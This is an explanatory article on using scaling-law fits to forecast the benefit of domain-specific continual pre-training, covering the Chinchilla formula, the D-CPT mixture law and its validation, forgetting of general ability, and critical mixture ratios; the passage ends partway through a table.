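# Using scaling-law fits to predict the benefit of domain training for language models

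## Domain training, loss and scaling laws

Continual pre-training (CPT) continues training an existing language model to predict the next word, using new text that usually comes from one specialised field. It gives a developer a better model of medical or financial writing, for example, for a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training text and sometimes other quantities. Developers fit scaling laws to small training runs and use them to forecast the results of large ones.

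A hospital group with several billion words of clinical notes, or a law firm with decades of contracts and briefs, can download a general model and continue training it on that text. Cleaning the text, renting processors and testing the result all cost money, and the organization spends most of it before anyone can see whether the model improved. With a forecast from small training runs, the organization could learn how large the gain will be while it can still cancel the project. But the usual forecast covers only the model's error at predicting the next word, which is narrower than the improvement the organization has in mind.

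### Continual pre-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Continued pre-training (CPT) applies the same procedure to specialist text, starting from a general model called the base model. The base model has already learned the grammar and much of the common knowledge needed to predict specialist text, so the new run can be short. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) gives the example of FinPythia, whose developers trained the general model Pythia-6.9B on about 23.9 billion tokens of financial text, roughly 8% of the amount Pythia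 was originally trained on.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples, unlike CPT, trains the model on pairs, such as a discharge note and the billing code a clinician chose for it, so that the model learns to produce the code from the note. Labelling takes expert time, and the skill it teaches is narrow. CPT needs only raw text and makes the model more familiar with the field as a whole. A developer can do both, with CPT first.

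Training on specialist text alone tends to cause forgetting, a loss of general ability, because the updates make the specialist text more probable without protecting anything else. Faroz trained a model of 125 million parameters on a billion tokens of educational web pages, and its scores on three general tests fell by 2.9% on average. The standard remedy is to mix in a general corpus, broad text like that used to train the base model. Faroz cites work in which replaying as little as 1 to 5% of the original data was enough to limit forgetting. However, every general token uses compute that a specialist token could have used. *D-CPT Law* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the share of each kind of text, the mixture ratio r, in a scaling law for CPT (the mixture law).

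### Loss and perplexity

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of that text, in units called nats per token. If the model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 4.6, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 4.6 tokens. A 0.1-nat drop in loss cuts perplexity by about 10% whatever the starting point.

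Loss levels are not comparable across fields. With base models of 1.8 billion parameters, Que and colleagues measured a loss near 0.73 on music and near 1.73 on chemistry after CPT, probably just because written music is more repetitive than chemistry papers. A developer can instead compare loss on the same held-out text before and after training.

Researchers had evidence that CPT helps before they had formulas for how much. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, continued training RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words, on four kinds of text. On biomedical papers the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, and the score on a task about chemicals and proteins rose from 81.9 to 84.2. On news, which RoBERTa already modeled well, the loss rose slightly, and one of two task scores improved, but by less than its spread across repeat runs. Hernandez,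 Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models that learned Python from scratch with models that had first trained on English text. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the from-scratch model needed about a thousand times that much additional Python to catch up. The advantage of training on English first shrank as Python text became plentiful, and the smallest models ended up worse for it. Hernandez and colleagues call their second stage "fine-tuning", but it used no labels and is CPT in the sense used here.

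### The Chinchilla formula

The mixture law and many other scaling laws start from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the losses of over 400 models. It takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained to test their conclusions:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

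L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. Increasing model size or training data cannot remove it.

A/N^α is the extra loss a model has, compared with the ideal predictor, because it has only N parameters. Perfect training would not remove it, but it shrinks as the model grows.

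B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues found β = 0.28 (with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34 and B = 410.7). At that exponent, doubling the text reduces this term by about 18%, and halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. Because the terms add, more text doesn't reduce the loss caused by a model being too small.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models from scratch. In CPT, the base model's earlier training has already removed most of the data penalty on general text, D counts only the new tokens, and the loss floor is that of the specialist text. Loss curves can then be very flat. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) fitted a power law to CPT on US company filings and found exponents far below 1 and raw loss curves that looked almost level. A developer in that position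 has to forecast a small difference between two losses, which is much harder than forecasting either loss to within a few per cent.

### Fitting and extrapolation

To fit the formula, a developer trains models of several sizes on several amounts of text and records the final loss of each run. A search algorithm then adjusts the five constants until the formula's predictions lie as close as possible to the recorded losses. "As close as possible" needs a definition, and the usual choice is the Huber loss. Despite the name, it scores the formula and has nothing to do with the language model's own loss. If z is the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and the observed loss, the Huber loss is

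$$\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \ \text{ if } |z| \le \delta, \qquad \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The Huber loss grows with the square of small gaps between predicted and observed values but only linearly with large ones, so a single outlying run cannot pull the whole curve towards itself. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ, the threshold between the two, to 0.001, a gap of about 0.1%. A gap ten times that size adds 19 times as much to the penalty as a gap at the threshold, compared with 100 times under a purely squared loss.

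R² then summarises how well the finished formula matches the points:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{observed} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{observed} - \text{average observed})^2}$$

R² is the share of the variation in the losses that the formula reproduces. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the average loss every time. On runs that weren't used in the fit, R² can be negative, as *M³ Scaling Law* (2024) notes. Even a high R² can leave errors that matter to a developer. If the observed losses are spread evenly between 2 and 3 nats because the runs include small and large models, an R² of 0.97 still allows a typical error of 0.05 nats, which could be as large as the gain the developer hopes to get from domain training.

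The fitting step can go wrong even when the runs are sound. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published plot, refitted the formula, and got clearly different constants. The original search had stopped too early because of a scaling choice in the code, as a lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The last two rows below apply both versions of the formula, with unrounded constants, to Chinchilla's size and training text.

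| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Further fall in loss if the text doubles | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The two forecasts differ by less than 3% on the loss but by a third on the gain from more text, and that gain is the reason to pay for further training.

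Differences between fits grow when the formula is extrapolated beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for every version of the formula that matched the points at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic versions disagreed by a factor of between 14 and 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. That figure overstates the uncertainty in most CPT forecasts. On a flat curve, a tiny disagreement about loss becomes a huge one about compute, and a developer who fits on models of up to 4 billion parameters and then trains one of 7 billion extrapolates much less. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that laws fitted to very small models predicted well about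 one order of magnitude up. Beyond that, estimates from different samples of runs diverged, mainly because each gave a different value for the floor E.

The formula should be tested on runs left out of the fit. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) does this by leaving out the largest model of each family and forecasting it from the rest. Such tests are uncommon. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that most reported no meaningful validation, and that the field had no agreed limit on how far a law can be extrapolated. The choice of which runs to include also matters. For a fit to chemistry models, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) excludes the runs on 0.7 and 1.3 billion tokens because their loss had not settled, which leaves 21 points. That is defensible,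 but it removes the range where a developer with a small archive would be working.

Forecasts also cost money because they require small training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), these runs together used about as much compute as the large runs they were meant to predict, although the large runs could have continued for much longer. A hospital planning a single modest run may do better to start it and monitor the loss than to fit a scaling law first.

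### From small runs to value in use

A buyer who acts on such a forecast relies on a chain of inference:

small runs → fitted law → forecast loss → forecast task score → value in use

A task score is accuracy, or another measure of success, on a benchmark or real task. Each arrow can fail while the others hold. Badly tuned small runs can make the law undetectable. Lourie and colleagues found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Their models had 4 to 34 million parameters, and larger models are less sensitive to tuning. A law can also fit the small runs but mispredict the large one, as above. The loss forecast can be exactly right while the task score barely changes. Lourie and colleagues caution that loss is a proxy for ability only while the training data stay fixed, and CPT changes the data. Finally, a model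 can answer more medical exam questions without saving a hospital anything, if the staff need reliable summaries of messy records.

"Benefit" can mean three different things along this chain, and published results often slide between them.

The benefit of domain training can mean a lower loss than the base model's on specialist text. Scaling laws forecast this loss, and Que and colleagues validated the mixture law against it.

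The benefit of domain training can mean a higher task score than the base model's. Faroz reports that FinPythia beat Pythia-6.9B by an average of 8.3 percentage points on financial tasks. Relative gains need more care. Faroz's own 8.1% gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is a rise from 23.0% to 24.9% of questions right, and guessing gets 25% because each question has four options.

Benefit can also mean a higher task score than a stronger general model that is available by the time the work is done. The hospital will face this comparison, and the FinPythia figure does not address it. If CPT adds 8 points to the base model, and a general model released in the meantime scores 10 points above the base model at a similar price, the hospital has paid for a model that scores 2 points lower. It could repeat CPT on the newer model, but this would add to the cost, and its forecast was fitted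 to the old model. However, a hospital that cannot send patient notes to an outside provider only has to beat the general models that it can run itself.

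## The mixture law fitted on six fields

The Chinchilla formula does not include the share of specialist text in a training run, so a developer who plans to mix two corpora needs a different formula. In 2024 Que and colleagues published the D-CPT Law (domain-specific continual pre-training), fitted to runs that started from Qwen-1.5, a family of open Alibaba models. They used it to choose mixture ratios and model sizes, and built a second version for fields in which a developer has made only a few short runs. Later laws add the learning-rate schedule and the base model's starting loss. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) adds the perplexity of the training text, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) adds the repetition of scarce specialist text.

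### The terms of the formula

$$L(N,D,r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

L is the validation loss on one corpus, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of new training tokens, both specialist and general. The mixture ratio r is the share of those tokens that comes from the corpus used to measure L. The other nine symbols are fitted constants.

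A developer fits the formula twice, once for the loss on the domain corpus and once for the loss on the general corpus. A run with 90% domain text has r = 0.9 in the domain fit and r = 0.1 in the general fit.

E and A/N^α mean what they mean in the Chinchilla formula: a floor, and a penalty for having only N parameters.

C/(r+ε)^γ is a penalty that depends only on the share. It drops steeply as the share rises from zero, then levels off. Without ε, it would be infinite for a run with no relevant text; the fitted ε is usually near 0.1. Because extra tokens do not reduce this penalty, under the mixture law a run at 50% specialist text never catches up with a run at 90%.

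B·r^η/D^β is the part of the loss that extra tokens can still remove. It grows with r, the share of relevant text, so each extra token lowers the loss more when r is larger. A larger share still reduces the loss overall, because the share penalty falls faster than this term rises.

Que and colleagues did not publish their fitted constants, so this example uses invented ones to show the sizes involved: E = 0.5, A = 0.6, α = 0.3, B = 0.05, β = 0.3, η = 1.2, C = 0.4, γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1. The model has 4 billion parameters and trains on 10 billion tokens, and the formula takes both numbers in billions. The last two rows use unrounded terms.

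| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A/N^α | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| B·r^η/D^β | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| C/(r+ε)^γ | 0.491 | 0.400 |
| Loss | 1.397 | 1.318 |
| Perplexity | 4.04 | 3.74 |

Raising the specialist share from half to nine-tenths cuts the loss by 0.08 nats and perplexity by about 8%. Doubling the tokens lowers the loss by only 0.004 at r = 0.9 and 0.002 at r = 0.5. The formula also predicts a higher loss when general text is added to a fixed amount of specialist text. A run of 18 billion tokens at r = 0.5 contains the same 9 billion specialist tokens as the run of 10 billion at r = 0.9, but its loss is 1.396, hardly better than that of the shorter run at r = 0.5.

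### Four requirements and four rejected formulas

Que and colleagues first listed how the losses in their runs behaved, then looked for a formula that behaved the same way. They set four requirements, which they call adaptability, explicit trends, implicit trends and consistency.

Adaptability means that the formula gives a finite loss for every share from 0 to 1. The constant ε is there for this reason.

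Explicit trends are those visible in any plot of the runs. Loss falls with a larger model, more tokens, or a larger share of relevant text.

The implicit trend concerns tokens and share together. An extra token should lower the loss more when the share is higher, or in symbols

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial D\,\partial r} < 0.$$

Que and colleagues trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters on mixes of legal and general text and measured how far the general loss fell over each 5,000 training steps. It fell further in the runs with more general text. Their explanation is that irrelevant text acts as noise, so each token is more useful when the mix contains less of it.

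The mixture law is consistent, meaning that it turns into the Chinchilla formula when r stays fixed. C/(r+ε)^γ is then a constant that can be added to E, and B·r^η becomes a new B. Experiments gave a reason to want this property. On runs trained on half code and half general data, the Chinchilla formula fitted the code losses with an R² of 0.993, compared with 0.889 for an older formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020.

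Five candidates shared the terms E + A/N^α and differed in their other terms. The R² values in the table are averages over the six fields.

| Remaining terms | Constants | R², general loss | R², domain loss | Requirement missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Br^{\eta}/D^{\beta} + C/(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}$ (chosen) | 9 | 0.997 | 0.980 | none |
| $B/D^{\beta} + C/(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}$ | 8 | 0.994 | 0.977 | implicit trend: an extra token has the same value at every share |
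| $\left(B/D^{\beta} + C/(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}\right)^{\eta}$ | 9 | 0.996 | 0.978 | consistency: the outer power remains at fixed r |
| $B\,b^{r}/D^{\beta} + C/c^{r}$ | 8 | 0.994 | 0.978 | explicit trends: loss can rise with the share |
| $B/(rD+(1-r)\sigma)^{\beta}$ | 6 | 0.950 | 0.951 | consistency: a constant remains beside D at fixed r |

The last candidate treats any amount of general text as worth a fixed number of specialist tokens, σ, and it fits clearly worse than the others. The domain R² values of the other four lie within 0.003 of each other, so the choice among them rested almost entirely on the requirements. The case against the candidate with b^r and c^r is weak, because a lower limit on its constant C would make its loss fall as the share increases everywhere in the fitted range, and the chosen formula needs the same kind of limit.

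The published version of the paper adds two more formulas that meet all four requirements. One replaces r^η with e^r and the other replaces it with (r+ε)^η. The second fits the domain losses marginally better than the chosen formula, with an average R² of 0.9801 against 0.9796. Que and colleagues say the exact choice is not crucial once a formula meets the requirements. That seems right within the range of the runs. Outside that range, formulas that fit equally well can give different predictions, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found for Chinchilla fits. When the share r is zero, for example, the chosen formula gives a loss that never changes with training, while the version with (r+ε)^η gives one that keeps falling.

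### Fitting under constraints

Nothing in the chosen formula forces the loss to fall as the share rises, because one term grows with r while another shrinks. The slope with respect to r is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{B\,\eta\,r^{\eta-1}}{D^{\beta}} - \frac{\gamma\,C}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma+1}},$$

and it has to be negative. The positive part is largest when D is smallest, and the smallest D in the runs was 0.131 billion tokens. The negative part is weakest at r = 1. Putting the two worst cases together gives a condition that is enough everywhere:

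$$\eta > 1, \qquad C > C_0 = \frac{B\,\eta\,(1+\varepsilon)^{\gamma+1}}{\gamma\,D_{\min}^{\beta}}.$$

The condition on η keeps the positive part from growing without bound as r approaches zero. In the invented example, C₀ is 0.315 and C is 0.4, so the example qualifies.

An unconstrained search sometimes returned constants that broke the condition, so Que and colleagues made the search adjust two substitute numbers, η₁ and c₁, and set η = 1 + e^(η₁) and C = C₀ + e^(c₁). An exponential is always positive, so every candidate obeys the condition. The search uses L-BFGS, a standard method that reduces the penalty step by step and estimates the curvature from its recent steps. The penalty is the Huber loss on logarithms with a threshold of 0.001, the same as for Chinchilla.

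The search begins from a grid of starting values, and Que and colleagues list as a limitation that different starting values can lead to significantly different results. This warning deserves some weight, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original Chinchilla constants came from a search that had stopped too early. Outsiders can download the training texts but cannot easily check the fit, because the code belongs to the company. A developer who wants to use the mixture law has to fit it from scratch, and should probably repeat the fit from several grids to see whether the forecasts change.

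### The runs

The runs covered all 162 combinations of three Qwen-1.5 model sizes (0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters), six fields, and nine shares of specialist data (0, 10, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 90 and 100%). The general corpus was Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. Que and colleagues describe all the corpora as large enough for the runs, so the results do not cover the case of a developer who has to repeat a small archive many times.

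Each training step used 131,072 tokens, and Que and colleagues recorded the validation loss every 1,000 steps, so the dataset sizes run from 0.13 billion to 26 billion tokens. The June 2024 preprint gives the run length as 20,000 steps in its main text and 200,000 in an appendix. Only 200,000 steps produce 26 billion tokens, and the published version gives that number in both places.

The experiments took about 150,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, which are used for AI training. Split evenly, that is 25,000 hours per field, or a little over two months on the 16 processors that each run used. Que and colleagues call this much computing prohibitive for most people. They found that recording the loss 40 times per run instead of 200, which reduces evaluation and storage but not training, left R² practically unchanged. The 200 readings from one run therefore carry little more information than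 40 of them, so the number of runs is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of data points.

To build each field's validation set, the team drew 5,000 random samples and measured their perplexity under four large open models. They discarded any sample whose perplexity was in the highest tenth under all four models, then drew 1,000 samples from the rest. This removes garbled files, but it may also remove text that is just unusual, such as abbreviated clinical notes or heavily formatted contracts. A developer whose archive is full of such text should expect a higher loss than a filtered set would show.

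In all runs, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, started at 0.00003 and decayed along a cosine curve. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows that a model partway through a cosine schedule is worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point, because the late, small steps account for much of the improvement. A loss that Que and colleagues recorded at 5 billion tokens came from a run scheduled for 26 billion. A developer who trains on 5 billion tokens with a schedule that ends there would probably reach a lower loss than the fitted formula gives.

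Que and colleagues tested none of these models on medical questions, programming problems or any other task.

### Fit by field

The table gives R² for the loss on each domain corpus. The first column of values is from fitting the formula to all the runs in a field. The other three are from tests that held out part of the data from the fit.

| Field | Domain corpus | All runs | Held-out model sizes | Held-out token counts | Held-out ratios |
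|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The Stack v2, source code | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Mathematics | Text gathered for the Llemma model | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.989 |
| Legal | Pile of Law, legal documents | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Chemistry | ChemRxiv, chemistry preprints | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Music | Symbolic music gathered for the MuPT model | 0.973 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
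| Medicine | Huatuo-26M, Chinese medical questions and answers | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Average | | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.913 | 0.972 |

The mixture law fits the general losses even better, with R² between 0.993 and 0.998 when fitted to all runs. This is unsurprising because the general corpus was the same every time.

Medicine has the lowest R² in the fit to all runs, and Que and colleagues call its fit poor. They note that the medical text was Chinese and the other five corpora English, but did not investigate whether language was the cause. The medical corpus also differs in format, because it consists of short questions and answers, so these runs don't show how much language, format and field each contributed to the poor fit.

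The medical fit may not be bad, despite its low R². Its Huber loss, 0.0076, is the smallest of the six, and music has the largest, at 0.0224. R² compares the errors with the spread of the losses, so modest errors would produce a low R² if the medical losses differed little from run to run. The low R² for medicine is probably due more to a small spread in the losses than to large errors. The experiment did not use English clinical notes, so the result is weak evidence about them either way.

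The Huber figures cannot be converted to an error in nats. With a threshold of 0.001, an average of 0.0076 per reading would mean the predictions were off by a factor of about 2,000, so the published figures are probably sums over many readings. They are useful only for ranking the fields roughly.

### Tests on held-out runs

The test on mixture ratios is the most convincing. Que and colleagues held out each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine ratios, fitted the formula to the other seven, and predicted the losses at the held-out pair. The average R² on the domain loss fell only from 0.980 to 0.972. A developer who has runs at a few ratios can be fairly confident in the formula's predictions for the ratios in between.

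To test forecasts across model sizes, they fitted the law on two of the three models and forecast the third. The average R² was 0.952, but only one of the three splits, forecasting the 4-billion model from the two smaller ones, resembles how a developer would use the law. The relation between loss and size depends on three constants, E, A and α, so three sizes are just enough to determine them, with none left over to check the shape of the curve. With two sizes, many combinations of the constants fit equally well, and the forecast for the third model depends partly on which combination the search reaches. The good scores suggest that the search tends to reach a sensible combination, but they don't show that the curve holds for a model of 30 billion parameters.

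Que and colleagues made one forecast beyond 4 billion parameters, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on a mix of 80% code and 20% general text. The predictions closely followed the measured general loss over a few billion tokens. Because general loss measures forgetting, this result does not show that the law forecasts specialist loss for a larger model.

The forecasts were weakest for token counts. The team cut each run's readings into three segments, fitted on two and forecast the third. The average R² was 0.913, with 0.885 for code and 0.844 for mathematics. On mathematics the rejected formula without r^η scored 0.964, so the factor, which Que and colleagues added to capture the implicit trend, made that forecast worse. As before, only one of the three splits involves forecasting a longer run from a shorter one. This test comes closest to a developer's question of how much more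 text will help, but its results warrant the most caution.

### The missing starting loss

Benefit, in the narrowest sense, is the base model's loss minus the loss after CPT. The mixture law predicts only the second of these. Setting D to zero doesn't give the base model's loss, because B·r^η/D^β grows without limit as D shrinks. In the invented example at r = 0.9, the law predicts a loss of 4.08 nats, or a perplexity of 59, after 1,000 tokens. A real model would still have about the same loss as the base model after so few tokens. The formula has no term for the base model's loss, and the data don't include it either, since the earliest measurement comes after 131 million tokens.

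The fix is to run the base model on the validation set before training starts, which takes little compute. If the base model in the example starts at 1.45 nats, the forecast of 1.318 means a gain of 0.132. If it starts at 1.35, the gain is only 0.032. An error of 0.02 in the forecast would be 15% of the larger gain and over 60% of the smaller one.

Two later papers build the starting point in. In Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, the formula follows the loss that the model would have reached by continuing on its old text, and adds a term for the change of text:

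$$\Delta L = B\left(1-(1+kS)^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here S is the sum of the learning rates over all the CPT steps so far, and B, k and β are fitted constants. The added term is zero at the start because S is zero, so the curve begins at the base model's own loss and forecasts the loss at every later step. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much computation a model trained from scratch on the new text would need to reach the base model's starting loss, and add that amount to the computation planned for CPT. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a starting loss of 2.08, they estimated 7.0 × 10²⁰ operations, a third of the 2.1 × 10²¹ planned for CPT. They used the total to choose learning rates and batch sizes, but the same idea could also be used to forecast loss.

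### Forecasting small gains

A formula with a high R² can still make errors as large as the gain a developer hopes for. For the 1.8-billion model, most of the legal losses lay between about 1.35 and 1.60 nats. If they were spread evenly over that range, the R² of 0.951 from the test on held-out model sizes would leave a typical error of about 0.016 nats. Que and colleagues measured a smaller difference in chemistry, using the same size of model and 10 billion tokens. Going from 90% to 100% chemistry text lowered the chemistry loss by 0.010 nats, from 1.732 to 1.722. With a typical error of 0.016, the formula could easily get the sign of such a difference wrong.

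That may be too harsh, because errors can cancel. If the formula overstates one model's loss by 0.02 at every ratio, its forecast of the difference between two ratios is still exact. R² doesn't measure whether errors cancel in this way. A developer can check by comparing the forecast and observed differences in loss between pairs of small runs that differ in one respect.

The mixture law may also forecast differences poorly, because it adds the size penalty as a separate term and so forecasts the same gain from more tokens or a higher share at every model size. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of changing the text did not depend on size for models between 106 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which supports the law. But *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that larger models gain more from a limited amount of specialist text, at least when they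 learn it from scratch. A developer who fits the law on small models and then trains a big one may therefore see a larger gain than forecast, particularly with a small archive.

### Training on specialist text alone

The mixture law fails when the share of the relevant corpus is close to zero. Que and colleagues trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model on mixes of legal and general text. Its general loss fell during training, as the formula requires, when general text made up more than 10% of the mix, but rose when it made up 5% or less. Almost all the fields showed the same reversal, always at a share between 0 and 10%.

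They give two reasons for leaving the gap alone: developers rarely care about such small shares, and at those shares further training makes the model worse, which defeats the purpose. Both reasons are fair for the domain loss, since nobody trains on 3% medical text to get a better medical model. They don't hold for the general loss, because a developer who trains on specialist text alone, which is the simplest way to do CPT and a common one, has a general share of zero. The forecast of specialist loss is still valid in that case, because r = 1, but the forecast of forgetting is not.

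Forgetting in this case can be severe. In the chemistry runs with 10 billion tokens, the base model's general loss was 2.860. It rose to 2.905 after training on 90% chemistry text and to 3.467 after training on chemistry alone, which is a perplexity of 32, up from 17 for the base model. Dropping the last tenth of general text thus raised the general loss by 0.56 nats, while the gain on chemistry was 0.010.

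At a share of zero, r^η is also zero, so the formula predicts a general loss that stays constant however long the run. Que and colleagues suggest fitting the small shares separately, with a negative B, so that the loss rises with D. This would help at 2 or 5%, but not at zero, where B drops out whatever its sign. The variant with (r+ε)^η would not have this defect, which is perhaps the best argument for preferring it.

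Even where the formula works, the general loss can fall during training and still end above its starting value. The chemistry run with 10% general text ended 0.045 nats worse than the base model, so its general loss must have jumped early, before the decline that the formula describes. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, saw the same rise and fall in models first trained on 200 billion general tokens and then on 20 billion tokens of mixed text. They estimated that financial text could make up at most about 30% of the mix for a model of 460 million parameters, and 35% for one of 940 million, if the general loss was to fall back to within a set tolerance of its starting value.

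Whether the general loss recovers depends on the base model and the new text. Wang and colleagues report that it can drop below its starting value if the base model had little training or the new text resembles what the model was trained on. For a thoroughly trained base model and very different text, it never recovers, and more training steps often make it worse. Most open models that a hospital or law firm would download have been thoroughly trained. If such an organization trains only on its own documents, it should measure the general loss during the run, because the mixture law gives no usable forecast of it.

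## Choosing the amount of specialist text and the model size

With a fitted mixture law, a developer can compare the predicted results of many possible training runs and carry out only one. Que and colleagues used this approach to make three decisions, then trained models to check them. They chose the share of chemistry text when the loss of general ability had to stay within a limit, the share of music text when music text was scarce, and the size of a model to train on legal text with a fixed amount of computing.

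### A cap on the general loss

Under the mixture law, a larger specialist share always lowers the specialist loss and raises the general loss. If a developer caps the general loss, the best share is therefore the largest one that stays under the cap. Que and colleagues write the cap as a fraction T above the base model's general loss:

$$\min_{r_d} L_d(r_d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{L_g - L_g^0}{L_g^0} < T$$

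L_d and L_g are the forecast losses on the domain and general corpora, r_d is the domain share, and L_g⁰ is the base model's general loss. The developer measures L_g⁰ and then solves the general-loss formula for the r_d at which L_g = L_g⁰(1 + T).

The test used the 1.8-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and a T of 3%. The base model's general loss was 2.8602, so the cap was 2.9460. Under the formula, general loss reaches that cap at 92.4% chemistry text.

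| Loss at 92.4% chemistry | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2.9458 | 2.9445 |
| Chemistry | 1.7284 | 1.7291 |

Both forecasts were within 0.0015 nats, and every larger chemistry share the team tried broke the cap. This is a good result, since at a general share of 7.6% the general loss can reverse direction and the law can fail. But the team's main chemistry runs had already covered this model at chemistry shares of 90% and 100%, so the formula only had to interpolate over a small range.

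The general loss rises steeply, by 0.04 nats between 90% and 92.4%, so an error of 0.01 nats in the forecast would move the chosen share by less than one percentage point. The chemistry loss is only 0.003 nats lower at 92.4% than at 90%, so a developer who picked 90% out of habit would have given up almost nothing on chemistry and kept more general ability.

The law doesn't help choose T. A 3% rise in this loss is 0.086 nats, or a 9% rise in perplexity. Que and colleagues ran no tasks that would show how much worse such a rise makes the model for a user.

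### The critical mixture ratio

Gu and colleagues object that the mixture law's method minimizes specialist loss alone and neglects the trade-off with general loss. This is true of the music and legal applications, but not of the chemistry application, which uses a cap to make that trade-off. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the capped search as the most widely adopted strategy. A stronger objection, which Gu and colleagues do not make, is that the mixture law cannot represent a general loss that first rises and then falls.

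Their own method uses that rise and fall. They trained models of four sizes, from 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, in runs of 20 billion tokens that mixed general and financial text. They call a mixture ratio feasible if the general loss stops rising before the run ends and finishes no more than 0.05 nats above its starting value. The critical mixture ratio is the largest feasible share of specialist text.

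To find when the general loss stops rising, they fit its change since the start of CPT with two power terms, one pulling up and one pulling down:

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}}(T) = \alpha_2 T^{s_2} + \alpha_3 T^{s_3} + \beta_2$$

Strictly, their condition concerns a combined objective, the specialist loss plus λ times the excess general loss. They set λ between 100 and 7,000, so the general loss dominates, and the combined objective starts to fall almost exactly where the general loss peaks. A ratio is critical when the general loss peaks at the end of the run. Each model size has its own power law for the critical ratio, R = α₄T^(s₄) + β₃, where T is the length of the run, scaled so that T = 100 is 20 billion tokens.

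| Model size | Critical finance share, 20 billion tokens | Extrapolated to 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% | 52% |
| 940 million | 34.9% | 54% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% | 57% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the published constants at T = 250. A figure caption in the paper equates T = 250 with 500 billion tokens, but on the paper's own scale it is 50 billion. A developer who relied on the caption would overestimate the text needed to reach these shares tenfold.

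The critical ratio for the 460-million-parameter model was 36.7% on academic papers and 29.8% on finance. Academic papers made up about 10% of the base models' training text, and finance made up less, so Gu and colleagues conclude that a base model tolerates a higher share of specialist text from a field that was more common in its original training. That is plausible, but they compared only two fields on one model.

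Requiring the general loss to stop rising is much stricter than the 0.05-nat tolerance, as the next table shows for the 460-million-parameter model. The finance losses are measured, and the other two columns are calculated from the published constants.

| Finance share | Finance loss after 20 billion tokens | Rise in general loss after 20 billion tokens | Tokens until general loss peaks |
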